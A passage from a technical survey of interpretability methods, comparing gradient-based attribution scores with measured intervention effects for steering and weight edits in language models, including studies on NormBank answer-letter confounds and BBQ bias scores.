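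The general proof adds to $F$ a linear term that is zero on every observed activation. If the average change $\Delta(H)$ lies even partly outside the span of the differences between observed activations, the scores are compatible with any value of $\alpha$, positive or negative. The gradient determines $\alpha$ because it includes the slope of $F$ along directions in which the texts' activations never vary.

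How often this condition holds depends on the amount of data. Guo and colleagues evaluated prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside that span. Differences within a large and varied body of text could span the whole space, and the non-identification result would then no longer apply. A mean-difference direction at a single layer and position always lies inside the span, because it is a difference between averages of observed activations.

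A second theorem applies in these cases too. It splits the gap between $\alpha$ and the change that a linear probe would predict into three terms.

The first comes from curvature. If $F = h^3$ and the texts are at $h = 0$ and $h = 2$, the line through the two points has a slope of 4, but the local slopes, 0 and 12, average 6.

The second comes from features that vary together. In the previous section's two-number example, a probe on the inert number $h_2$ predicts that changing it by one unit has an effect of 3, but the real effect is zero.

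The third arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero for steering, which adds the same vector every time, but usually not for removing a feature or orthogonalizing a matrix. Suppose a component writes 10 along $d$ on one prompt in ten and nothing on the others, and $g\cdot d$ is 1 on that prompt and 0 elsewhere. The product of the two averages is 0.1, but the average of the products is 1. The formula for a weight edit therefore requires multiplying its two factors for each prompt and position before averaging.

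Guo and colleagues tested the distinction on GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. For features selected by a statistical importance method, the median first-order effect was 2.8–4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient. When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the output's change in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance partly because it read only the last position, where many of the features were never active, and the resulting predictions of no change counted as wrong.

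One of their prompts for Gemma-2-9B was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave the completion "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the importance method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only about a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

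Removing a group of up to ten features chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than removing features chosen by correlation or probe weight. This held for every combination of model and task, on prompts not used for selection. Gradient selection also had a larger effect than the importance method in three of the four models. These tests measured only how much the output changed, not whether the change was useful or what else it disturbed.

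The gradient's accuracy also depended on the size of the intervention. Its prediction was nearly exact for small steering steps and usually had the correct sign when the step matched a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Full orthogonalization removes everything a component writes along $d$, which may be a large change on some inputs and a small one on others. The same score can therefore be accurate for one prompt and badly wrong for another.

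## Where gradient scores disagree with measured effects

In a model with few enough components, researchers can intervene on each one and compare the measured effects with the gradient's ranking. A restricted edit misses components that score too low, so they can still produce the behaviour, and including components that score too high changes weights the model uses for other behaviours.

### Small transformers that reverse and sort

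In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. Each model had a 128-dimensional residual stream and four layers, with four attention heads and one MLP block per layer (20 components in all). Training lists had three to seven entries and test lists had eight to eleven, so a model could do well only if it had learned a procedure that works on longer lists. Ye trained ten models per task, each from a different random seed, and dropped one reversal model whose accuracy was outside the usable range.

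The gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. The measured effect was the drop in accuracy when Ye replaced the component's output with its average. Ye ranked the components by each measure and compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. Replacing outputs with zeros gave similar figures, 0.73 and 0.34. Among the sorting models, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. At the low end, components with larger gradients tended to have slightly smaller effects on accuracy.

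Many of the errors were related to layer depth. In the sorting models, second-layer heads had gradients about three times as large as last-layer heads and tended to rank too high, while last-layer heads tended to rank too low. Ye calls components with small gradients and large effects "Hidden Heroes". Removing the two clearest cases from each model cut accuracy on longer lists by an average of 36.4 percentage points for reversal and 13.9 for sorting. Large losses were to be expected because Ye chose these components by their measured effects, but an edit guided by gradient scores would have missed them.

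In the sorting models, removing one head with a large gradient and a small measured effect caused an average drop of 3.1 points, but removing such heads together caused a drop of 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the single removals predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss for one head. The ten models have 35 such heads in total, or 3.5 per model on average. If the joint test removed all of them, the single losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that. The gap is still large, and it suggests that the heads do overlapping work, so a model can lose any one of them but not all. The large gradients arguably reflected the importance of the group, which the single removals missed. An editor who selects several components therefore has to test them together, because testing them one at a time can badly understate the damage.

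Ye's score measures how strongly the loss responds to a component's weights in general, regardless of how an edit would change them, so it differs from attribution patching. Its low correlation on sorting is therefore weak evidence about scores that include the change. Redundancy, however, is a problem for any score that considers one component at a time.

### A fly-vision model with exhaustive tests

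*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested attribution patching on flyvis, a model of motion vision in the fruit fly. The wiring of flyvis comes from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Its remaining 734 parameters were trained so that the network could estimate movement in videos. All connections from one type of neuron to another share a single strength, which leaves 604 strengths to test. Dhawan intervened on each strength in ten trained versions of the model and measured the model's motion estimates for two patterns, one with moving stripes and one whose stripes also swap light and dark as they move.

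The result of an intervention depends on what replaces the connection's signal. Setting the signal to zero removes all of it, while replacing it with its average over other videos removes only what is specific to the current video. Suppose one connection carries a signal of 10 with an average of 9, another carries 4 with an average of 0, and the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each. Zeroing each one separately lowers the output by 10 and 4, so the first connection looks more important. Replacing each with its average lowers the output by 1 and 4, so the second now ranks higher.

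A gradient score has to use the same replacement as the intervention it is meant to predict. Dhawan computed scores for both replacements and compared them with the measured effects of replacing signals with their averages:

| Method | Replacement assumed by the score | Rank correlation (moving stripes / swapping stripes) | Strongest 20 connections that the method also put in its top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
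| Attribution patching | Zero | 0.19 / 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Attribution patching | Average | 0.88 / 0.86 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 0.12 / 0.01 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Average | 0.57 / 0.39 | 10.1 |

The mismatched scores were almost useless for ranking all 604 connections, but still identified about half of the strongest 20. Someone using them to choose what to edit might pick a reasonable shortlist but misjudge how many components to include, or how each component's intended effect compares with its side effects.

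Scores from a pair of prompts also assume a different change from the one that weight orthogonalization makes. They assume that a component's output on one prompt is replaced with its output on the other, whereas orthogonalization removes only what the component writes along $d$. If a head's output is the same on both prompts and includes 3 along $d$, its patching score is zero, but orthogonalizing it removes all 3. Finding a circuit with prompt pairs and then orthogonalizing its components therefore creates the kind of mismatch Dhawan measured. The two-factor formula for a weight edit avoids this mismatch because it starts from the change that the edit makes.

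Even with the right replacement, both methods missed strong connections. Across ten models and two patterns, the lists of the 20 connections with the largest measured effects have 400 entries. Attribution patching ranked 72 of these outside its own top 40, and integrated gradients ranked 127 outside its own. About half of the connections that attribution patching missed were inhibitory, but so were 43–46% of all the strongest connections, so the type of connection doesn't explain the misses. Integrated gradients surprisingly did worse, although it was designed to correct the straight-line approximation. A likely reason is that Dhawan's version weakens all 604 connections together along its path, while the measured effects come from changing one connection at a time.

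Even if the effect of each connection is measured perfectly, a list of the strongest ones can leave out much of what a behaviour needs. Dhawan tested this in Flyvis by keeping only the top-ranked connections, setting the rest to zero, and checking whether the model still estimated the motion correctly in at least six of eight clips. This took a median of 320 of the 604 connections when they were ranked by measured effect, and all 604 when they were ranked by attribution patching. Flyvis is a recurrent network with no attention heads, so these proportions may not hold for language models.

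### Saturation and cancellation

In a transformer, one common source of misses is the step in which a head decides where to attend. The head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, which gives an attention score $a_j$ for each position $j$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

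Softmax is nearly flat when one score is far above the others. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions and the first score is 8 higher, so the first position gets a weight of 0.9997. A patch to one key changes the difference from 8 to −2. The weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, but the slope at the starting point is so small that attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.003.

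Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the queries and keys of the open model Pythia-12B. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, it would multiply the true drop of 0.88 in the attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. Correcting all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in ranking the attention components.

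The second correction handles cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. It uses the backward passes described earlier, each of which blocks the gradient through one layer. The two corrections together are called AtP\*. In the Barcelona example, the second correction greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that the plain method had missed most badly. Two of these had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so later layers must have cancelled most of the direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so something else must explain why the plain method missed it.

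Cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. For a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain method for neurons and only the softmax correction for attention components. This is the more relevant advice for a weight edit, which has to work on many prompts. But the softmax correction applies only to the scores of queries and keys. Orthogonalization usually changes the outputs of heads and neurons, whose scores still depend on the ordinary gradient through the softmax of later heads.

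Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large an effect a shortlist could have missed. They patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the average effect of groups that contain a given component with that of groups that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest missed effect. Someone editing the weights could use the bound to judge how strong a route the edit might leave open. The calculation assumes that the effects of different components are roughly additive, the assumption that failed in Ye's sorting models.

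### Redundancy and compensation

AtP\* better estimates the effect of changing one component. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which that effect is misleading. An attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions and 0 to a third. The first two positions each supply a value of 1 and the third supplies 0, so the head's output is 1. If an experimenter removes the attention score of either of the first two positions, softmax shifts its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. If the experimenter removes both scores, the weight shifts to the third position and the output drops to 0.

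The gradient is zero as well. Let $u_j$ be how much the output measure $m$ gains per unit of attention to position $j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(u_j - \sum_k s_k u_k\Big)$$

The bracket compares position $j$ with the average over the positions the head attends to. In the example both are 1, so the result is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. Everything that helped produce these attention scores, including heads and neurons in earlier layers, therefore gets too little credit along this path.

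Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. They calculated the effect within the attention step so that later components couldn't compensate. The joint effect was often larger than the sum of the separate effects.

The GIM method changes the backward pass in three places without changing the model's predictions. The first change divides the attention scores by 2 before recalculating the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as before, the original weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.0045. With the flatter weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, the gradient is 0.030. The extra attention to the third position lowers the average in the bracket, so the first two scores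 no longer look irrelevant.

Normalization rescales the stream, so when a component is removed, it can scale up what remains and hide part of the removal's effect. To prevent this, GIM's second change is to treat the scaling factor as a constant. The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, a rule that Edin and colleagues took from earlier work.

One test of the scores removed the highest-scoring input tokens one after another and averaged the drop in output, as a share of the original. On a fact-checking dataset with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the drop was 0.62 with GIM, 0.39 with the plain gradient multiplied by the input and 0.28 with integrated gradients. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies the backward pass, reached 0.60 and beat GIM on some other combinations of model and dataset. When the methods scored the model's internal representations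 instead, GIM did best in early layers and integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones. These tests remove many items cumulatively, so a method does better on them if it finds redundant groups.

The reason GIM works is less clear. The softmax change sometimes made the scores worse in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Edin and colleagues say they can't establish that its benefit elsewhere comes from correcting for redundancy. The change could still help an editor when two earlier heads supply the same information to a later one. A method that predicts the effect of each head alone may reject both, while a score like GIM's could put both on the shortlist.

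Some components start to contribute only after another is removed. Edin and colleagues argue that these backup components deserve no credit for the original output, just as a disease that would have killed someone later isn't the cause of death. That rule is reasonable for explaining an output, but a backup component could let a behaviour survive an edit. Its gradient on the original model may not reveal it, but recomputing the scores on the edited model could.

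### Directions that depend on the context

An accurate score for one input may still be wrong for the next. In the two-factor formula, the sensitivity $g\cdot d$ comes from a gradient that changes with the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examine this dependence using the total probability of the next tokens that express a concept as the output measure. With that choice, the sensitivity is a product of three numbers:

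$$g\cdot d = \sigma_p(Jd)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{corr}_p(r, Jd)$$

As before, $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream. The vector $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first number, capacity, is large if a push along $d$ changes the likely tokens' logits by different amounts. The second, responsiveness, depends only on how probable the concept is. If the concept's tokens have a total probability $q$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 for $q = 0.5$ but about 0.01 for $q = 0.0001$. The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over others. Because responsiveness is small when a behaviour is very unlikely, every component gets a small score on such prompts, so gradients for an edit should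 come from prompts where the behaviour could plausibly occur.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they took eight neutral texts and calculated the direction best aligned with the concept at each sampled position. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were almost perpendicular. They were more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction from one text achieved less than 10% of the best possible alignment in another text in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. These figures may exaggerate the problem for weight editing, because the calculation selects the best-aligned direction even where that direction barely affects the output.

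In a further experiment, Shafran and Geva added ordinary mean-difference directions to the stream in 16,000 passages of web text. They grouped the results by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment each fell in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, the increase in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the intervention could make the concept less likely, so an edit with a good average effect can have the opposite effect on some texts.

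The estimated effect of adding a direction also depends on the word at which it is added. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the final word as at earlier ones. But a direction for "green" was much better aligned at the earlier word "green", and adding it there had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large.

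The local gradient did track these differences. Shafran and Geva recalculated the estimated effect at every step of generation and steered only at the quarter of positions where it was highest. The combined score for concept and fluency was better than with randomly chosen positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Steering at the lowest-scoring positions was 15.5% worse than steering at random ones. Unlike a run-time method, a weight edit can't choose its positions this way, so an editor has to rely on the signed average over texts and positions.

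### Curvature and the size of an edit

Even for a single input, curvature limits how large an edit can be before the gradient predicts its effect poorly. If the output measure has slope $b$ and curvature $\lambda$ along some direction, the second-order error stays below 10% of the prediction as long as the stream moves less than $0.2\,b/\lambda$. With a slope of 1, the stream can move up to 20 if the curvature is 0.01, but only 0.2 if the curvature is 1.

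In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured curvature by calculating second derivatives of the loss on a desired first token with respect to a steering vector. They did this for four behaviours at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In these 36 cases, the most curved direction they found had between 50 and 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest. They studied run-time steering and didn't test gradient scores. But if curvature varies this much, a single edit strength is unlikely to be both small enough for a first-order estimate to hold along every direction and large enough to be useful.

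They then steered with only the part of the mean difference that lay along the 15 most curved directions, scaled up to full size. The model preferred an undesired first token to the desired one on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the case. Random directions gave 60–86% in most cases, which makes this result less striking. A better test is to remove the curved part from the steering vector. This improved the generated text in all 25 cases they tried, even though that part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. In one Mistral layer, the score for positive sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Removing too many directions did harm. When they steered a Llama model towards correcting users' misconceptions, removing 5 worked best and removing 25 was worse.

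Shafran and Geva also improved steering by keeping the most sensitive directions, which appears to conflict with this result. They trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Compared with ordinary probes, these raised the median steering score by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But the new probes often did about as well as the mean difference, so the restriction mostly fixed a weakness of probes.

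The two groups rank directions by closely related matrices. The main part of the curvature that Azizi and colleagues calculate has the same form as Shafran and Geva's capacity matrix, $J^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, averaged over prompts. Both findings could hold if the few most sensitive directions are erratic and the next hundred or so carry most of the useful effect, but neither group tested this. If so, confining an edit to the part of a direction that affects the output also concentrates the edit where the gradient's prediction fails soonest. Anyone making the edit would then need to measure its effect at several strengths instead of extrapolating from the slope at zero.

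## A steering direction split in two: answer labels on NormBank

A gradient can predict the output measure well and still select the wrong part of a direction if that measure is a poor proxy for the behaviour. This happened when Gao and colleagues split a steering direction in two. The small part that changed the output mostly carried a preference for an answer letter and very little of the social judgment they had built the direction from.

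### Reassigning the letters

NormBank is a collection of everyday situations, each labeled taboo, normal or expected. The label can depend on a single detail. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Gao and colleagues paired situations like these and asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify them, always with the answer key A = taboo, B = normal, C = expected. They recorded the stream just after the word "Answer:", about three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged the differences within pairs to get a mean-difference direction, such as the one from taboo to expected.

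Under that key, adding the direction raises C relative to A. The direction might push the model towards judging the behaviour as expected, or only towards the letter C. To find out which, Gao and colleagues kept the direction fixed and changed the key. Suppose the new key is A = expected, B = taboo, C = normal. A direction that represents the meaning should now raise A relative to B, while one that represents only the letter should still raise C relative to A. If steering changes the scores of A, B and C by −1, 0 and 2, the letter effect is 2 − (−1) = 3 and the meaning effect is −1 − 0 = −1. Steering has then moved the model towards the old letter, C, and away from the intended answer, A.

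Under the original key, the two effects are identical and averaged 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. Under the five other keys, the letter effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the meaning effect from −0.97 to 2.18. These figures exclude the effect of random vectors of the same length.

The letter C had also always been in the third row, so a further test shuffled the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The pull towards the corresponding symbol (C, Z or 3) was stronger than the pull towards the old row in all four models. This also held for the pairs that a model classified correctly under all six keys, so confusion about the new keys doesn't explain the result.

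When Gao and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. With all directions scaled to the same length, the meaning effect was slightly larger than the letter effect halfway through the layers, but the letter effect was larger at every later depth they tested. By the late layers, the stream at the answer position probably already contains the model's choice of letter, so a difference of averages would also capture that choice.

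### The part inside the gradient subspace

Gao and colleagues followed the recipe described earlier, using gradients of the three differences between letter logits. Only two of these differences are independent, because C minus A is the sum of C minus B and B minus A, so the smallest rank they considered was 2. But sensitivities vary between prompts, and capturing 90% of the squared gradient length on validation prompts required rank 4 in Llama, 8 in Mistral and Gemma, and 16 in Qwen. They then fixed the subspace, split the direction and added each part separately on test prompts. The table shows the change in the difference between two answers' probabilities, averaged over the five new keys.

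| Vector added to the stream | Squared length (full direction = 100%) | Letter effect (percentage points) | Meaning effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full direction | 100% | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| Part inside the subspace | 15.4% | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| Remainder | 84.6% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Part inside, rescaled | 100% | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Remainder, rescaled | 100% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Random vectors inside the subspace | 15.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
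| Random vectors outside it | 84.6% | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The part inside the subspace held 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder held 84.6% and kept 1.0%, and lengthening it didn't restore the effect. The separation was similar in every model, with the inside part keeping 93.3% to 103.5% of the effect. A share can exceed 100% because the later layers aren't linear, so the effects of the two parts needn't add up to exactly the full effect.

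The random vectors were matched to how the models' activations vary, and each had the same length as the part it replaced. Those inside the subspace changed the answer probabilities almost as much overall as the real inside part did, but they had almost no consistent letter effect. A vector therefore only has to lie in the subspace to influence the answer probabilities, but it must also point in a particular direction within the subspace to favour a particular letter.

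A subspace chosen without gradients can hold the same share of a direction but contribute far less to its effect. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecodeShare*, looked for directions along which activations vary in many tasks while a model generates its answer. These directions held 15–16% of the squared length of their steering vectors. Removing that share from the vectors left 81% of the steering effect on one set of questions and 94% on another, and on a third the effect grew by about half. The steering effect therefore came mostly from the rest of each vector. This kind of subspace still mattered to the model, because removing it from the model's own activations lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average.

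The 96.3% figure alone doesn't show whether the direction carries the answer's letter or its meaning. If later layers translated a judgment into a letter, the coordinates that carried the judgment would also affect the letter logits and so would lie in the gradient subspace. The split shows that the gradient subspace contains the influential part of the direction, but the evidence that this part mostly carries the letter comes from the reassigned keys.

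A direction built from gradients alone supports this reading. Gao and colleagues averaged the gradients that favour one letter over another, without using the situations' labels, and scaled the average to the length of the full direction. Its letter effect was 41.7 points, nearly twice that of the mean difference. Its cosine similarity was 0.33 with the full direction and 0.85 with the inside part. Selecting by gradient therefore brought the mean difference closer to a pure letter preference.

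The selected part kept most of its strength relative to the full direction when the answer symbols changed. Gao and colleagues tested it on new symbols without recalculating anything, and it had 95.0% of the full direction's effect with X/Y/Z and 83.3% with 1/2/3. The full direction had itself lost about half its effect with X/Y/Z and 87% with digits. The split didn't cause these losses, since the part and the full direction weakened together. The comparison covers only keys that a model had been shown to follow with all three sets of symbols, which left two new keys for Llama and one for Mistral.

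### Choosing what to differentiate

Removing the letter part reduced the direction's meaning effect from an already small 1.8 points to 0.6, so it did not leave a cleaner direction for the judgment. If the remainder contained the judgment, later layers made little use of it in that form.

The gradient correctly found whatever changes the letter logits, but changing the judgment requires a measure that follows the letters' meaning. One candidate is the logit of whichever letter means "expected" minus the logit of whichever letter means "taboo", averaged over all six keys. A push towards C raises this measure under the two keys where C means "expected", lowers it equally under the two where C means "taboo", and doesn't change it under the other two, so its average effect is zero. This cancellation requires averaging the gradients with their signs, because a singular value decomposition would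 bring the letter directions back.

Gao and colleagues also built the direction under each of the six keys and averaged the results. This reduced the letter effect relative to the meaning effect in all four models. In Llama and Gemma the meaning effect became the larger of the two, while in Mistral the letter effect was still slightly larger. Under the original key, the averaged direction had about a quarter of the original direction's effect (1.26 against 4.62). When the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the averaged direction had the larger effect (3.91 against 2.85). This word-answer result is more convincing than the letter results, because the letter tests used the same six keys as the averaged direction.

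Using a single key made a strong letter component likely. The usual precaution is to randomise which letter stands for the wanted answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this on 40 sets of questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They still found that, on many sets, steering worked much better when the wanted answer had one particular letter, and the better letter differed from set to set. Balancing the data cancels a constant preference for a letter, but it doesn't make the direction equally effective under every key.

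The conclusions change again when models answer freely instead of choosing a letter. Gao and colleagues took published directions for two Llama-2 chat models and compared multiple-choice scores with free answers, which three language models graded. The refusal direction strongly shifted the multiple-choice scores but didn't make the free answers refuse more. The sycophancy direction didn't raise the multiple-choice scores but raised the free-answer scores by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), sycophancy carried over to free answers in the expected order, but adding and subtracting the hallucination direction both raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Gradients from multiple-choice questions may therefore select a part of the direction that has little to do with how the model behaves in ordinary use.

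A direction may also carry something other than a letter or a meaning. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built vectors from correct answers minus wrong ones and added them to a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability gained more, even when it was the wrong one. A vector like this seems to strengthen the model's existing preference. An editor can check for this by reporting results separately for questions that the model initially gets right and wrong.

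### Where the pattern reverses

Gao and colleagues made the split only on NormBank and tested it by adding a vector once, at the last position of the prompt. A weight edit acts at every position, so the 96.3% and 1.0% results may not carry over to one. The problem with the output measure should still apply, because a restricted edit can use the same gradients to select components.

Steering only selected attention heads didn't remove the letter preference either. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues ranked heads by how well a probe could predict the label from them and steered only the best ones. In the three models where this worked under the original key, the letter effect was again larger than the meaning effect under all five new keys.

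Other tests gave the opposite pattern. Across all combinations of key, symbols and row order on NormBank, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter (2.20 against 1.55). It also favoured the meaning under every new key on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the other three models favoured the letter. But Qwen's result on NormBank depended on how it was measured, since Qwen favoured the letter when only the letters changed and the measure was a difference in probabilities.

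On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the four models on average favoured the meaning under all five new keys. This may be due to the task or to the choice of layer. For three of the models, this test used a layer about halfway through the network, where the meaning effect was also slightly larger on NormBank. Running both datasets at the same layers would separate the two explanations.

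### Different vectors with the same effect

The full NormBank direction and its inside part are about 67 degrees apart (their cosine is $\sqrt{0.154} \approx 0.39$), yet adding either one has nearly the same effect on the letters. This is a practical case of the non-identifiability that Venkatesh and Kurapath proved to first order, meaning that behaviour alone doesn't determine which steering vector produced it.

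Their own experiments are weaker evidence. They steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and then added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. This changed the classifier grades of the outputs by only about 0.12–0.13 standard deviations on average. Steering with mean-difference vectors and with vectors from a principal component analysis also produced similar grades, although the cosine between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Vectors that point partly in opposite directions should have partly opposite effects, so the similar grades for the pair at −0.54 may only mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

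In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits about as far as steering did, so it had a clear effect even if the classifiers barely detected it. It moved the logits 0.67–0.73 times as far as swapping the steering vector for a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat ratios below 1 as evidence of equivalence, but a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. If each vector has length 1, adding the perpendicular one is a change of length 1, while the swap is a change of about $\sqrt{2}$, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular.

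Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that 86–94% of the stream's dimensions have no effect on the output, by counting those along which activations hardly vary. They acknowledge that they didn't check this estimate against the model's derivatives, and the theorem by Guo and colleagues shows that low variation doesn't prove a dimension has no effect.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also reports similar behaviour from different vectors. Four ways of building a vector had comparable effects, and one vector worked on other sets of questions without being aligned with the vectors from those sets. That vector came from an early layer, which may account for the difference in direction. Extra assumptions can narrow the choice of vector. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that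 a separate vector for each concept is identifiable, apart from its scale, if the differences between paired texts involve only a few concepts at a time. Without that sparsity, each learned vector may change every concept at once.

Vectors that have the same effect when added to the stream can still have different effects when projected out, as in the earlier two-number example. So even if candidate vectors steer equally well, anyone editing the weights has to compare them as weight edits.

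## Social bias: directions found through outputs and directions found from means

Researchers have looked for directions behind social bias both by averaging activations and by measuring how a change affects the output. Their results can be used to compare the two kinds of direction on the same problem, although the tests often differ in how strongly each direction changes the model.

### A gender direction in GPT-J

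An early method for finding a direction through the output is causal direction extraction, which Fabien, of the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, described in a post on the Alignment Forum. The main experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The method needs pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". It runs the model on the second sentence but takes the part of the stream along a unit vector $d$ from the first:

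$$h' = h_B + dd^\top(h_A - h_B)$$

If $d$ carries everything the model uses about gender, the output should now match the output for the first sentence. With $p_A$ for the first sentence's next-token probabilities and $p'$ for the patched ones, gradient descent looks for

$$d = \arg\min_{\|d\|=1} \sum \big[\text{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p') + \text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p_A)\big]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This is activation patching along a single direction, with the direction itself as the thing to be learned.

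The training sentences were as simple as "She took", where the next word should be "her". The resulting direction also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. It slightly outperformed RLACE, which searches for a direction whose removal prevents linear classifiers from separating the two classes. A probe direction failed in GPT-J, and so did the gradient of "she" against "he", which reflects only very small changes.

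This objective doesn't penalise a direction for carrying information besides gender. Fabien tried a more general version on GPT-2 XL that also penalised changes on unrelated text, but the directions it found were always worse at closing the gap between "her" and "his".

In a later note, Fabien reported that causal direction extraction did much worse when the pairs came from web text with names and pronouns swapped automatically, while removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well. This may be because most words in such text don't depend on gender and the automatic swaps introduce other mismatches. Averaging can cancel some of this noise, but an objective that compares whole output distributions may fit it. Fabien also found that removing the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on benchmarks. Relying on stereotypes is a different behaviour from choosing the right pronoun,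 so the same direction doesn't necessarily control both.

### Preference and answer rate in BBQ

BBQ is a widely used test of stereotyping. Each question offers two people and an "unknown" option. In ambiguous questions the text doesn't settle the answer, so "unknown" is correct, while in disambiguated questions the text identifies the right person. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the score for ambiguous questions is a product:

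$$s_{\text{amb}} = r\,(2p - 1)$$

Here $r$ is the share of questions on which the model names a person, and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If a model names someone on 90% of questions and 60% of those answers fit the stereotype, it scores $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. If it names someone on only 45% of questions, the score falls to 0.09 even though $p$ is still 60%. The score for disambiguated questions is $2p - 1$, calculated on the questions where the model names a person.

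Li and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for the other person from the mean activation for the stereotype option. While the model ran, they subtracted a multiple of the residual stream's component along this direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the bias score on ambiguous questions in all 11 categories, by an average of 0.143. It lowered the score on disambiguated questions in only 8 categories, by an average of 0.020. On a sample of 1,500 disambiguated questions from six categories, 20.8% of answers switched to "unknown", which is always wrong for these questions. About 93% of these switches were in the religion and gender identity categories.

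A model can appear less biased just by abstaining more often. When Li and colleagues added only an instruction to abstain, "unknown" answers to ambiguous questions about age rose from 2.1% to 23.4%, and the share of stereotype options fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. Training can have a similar effect. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly enforces abstention.

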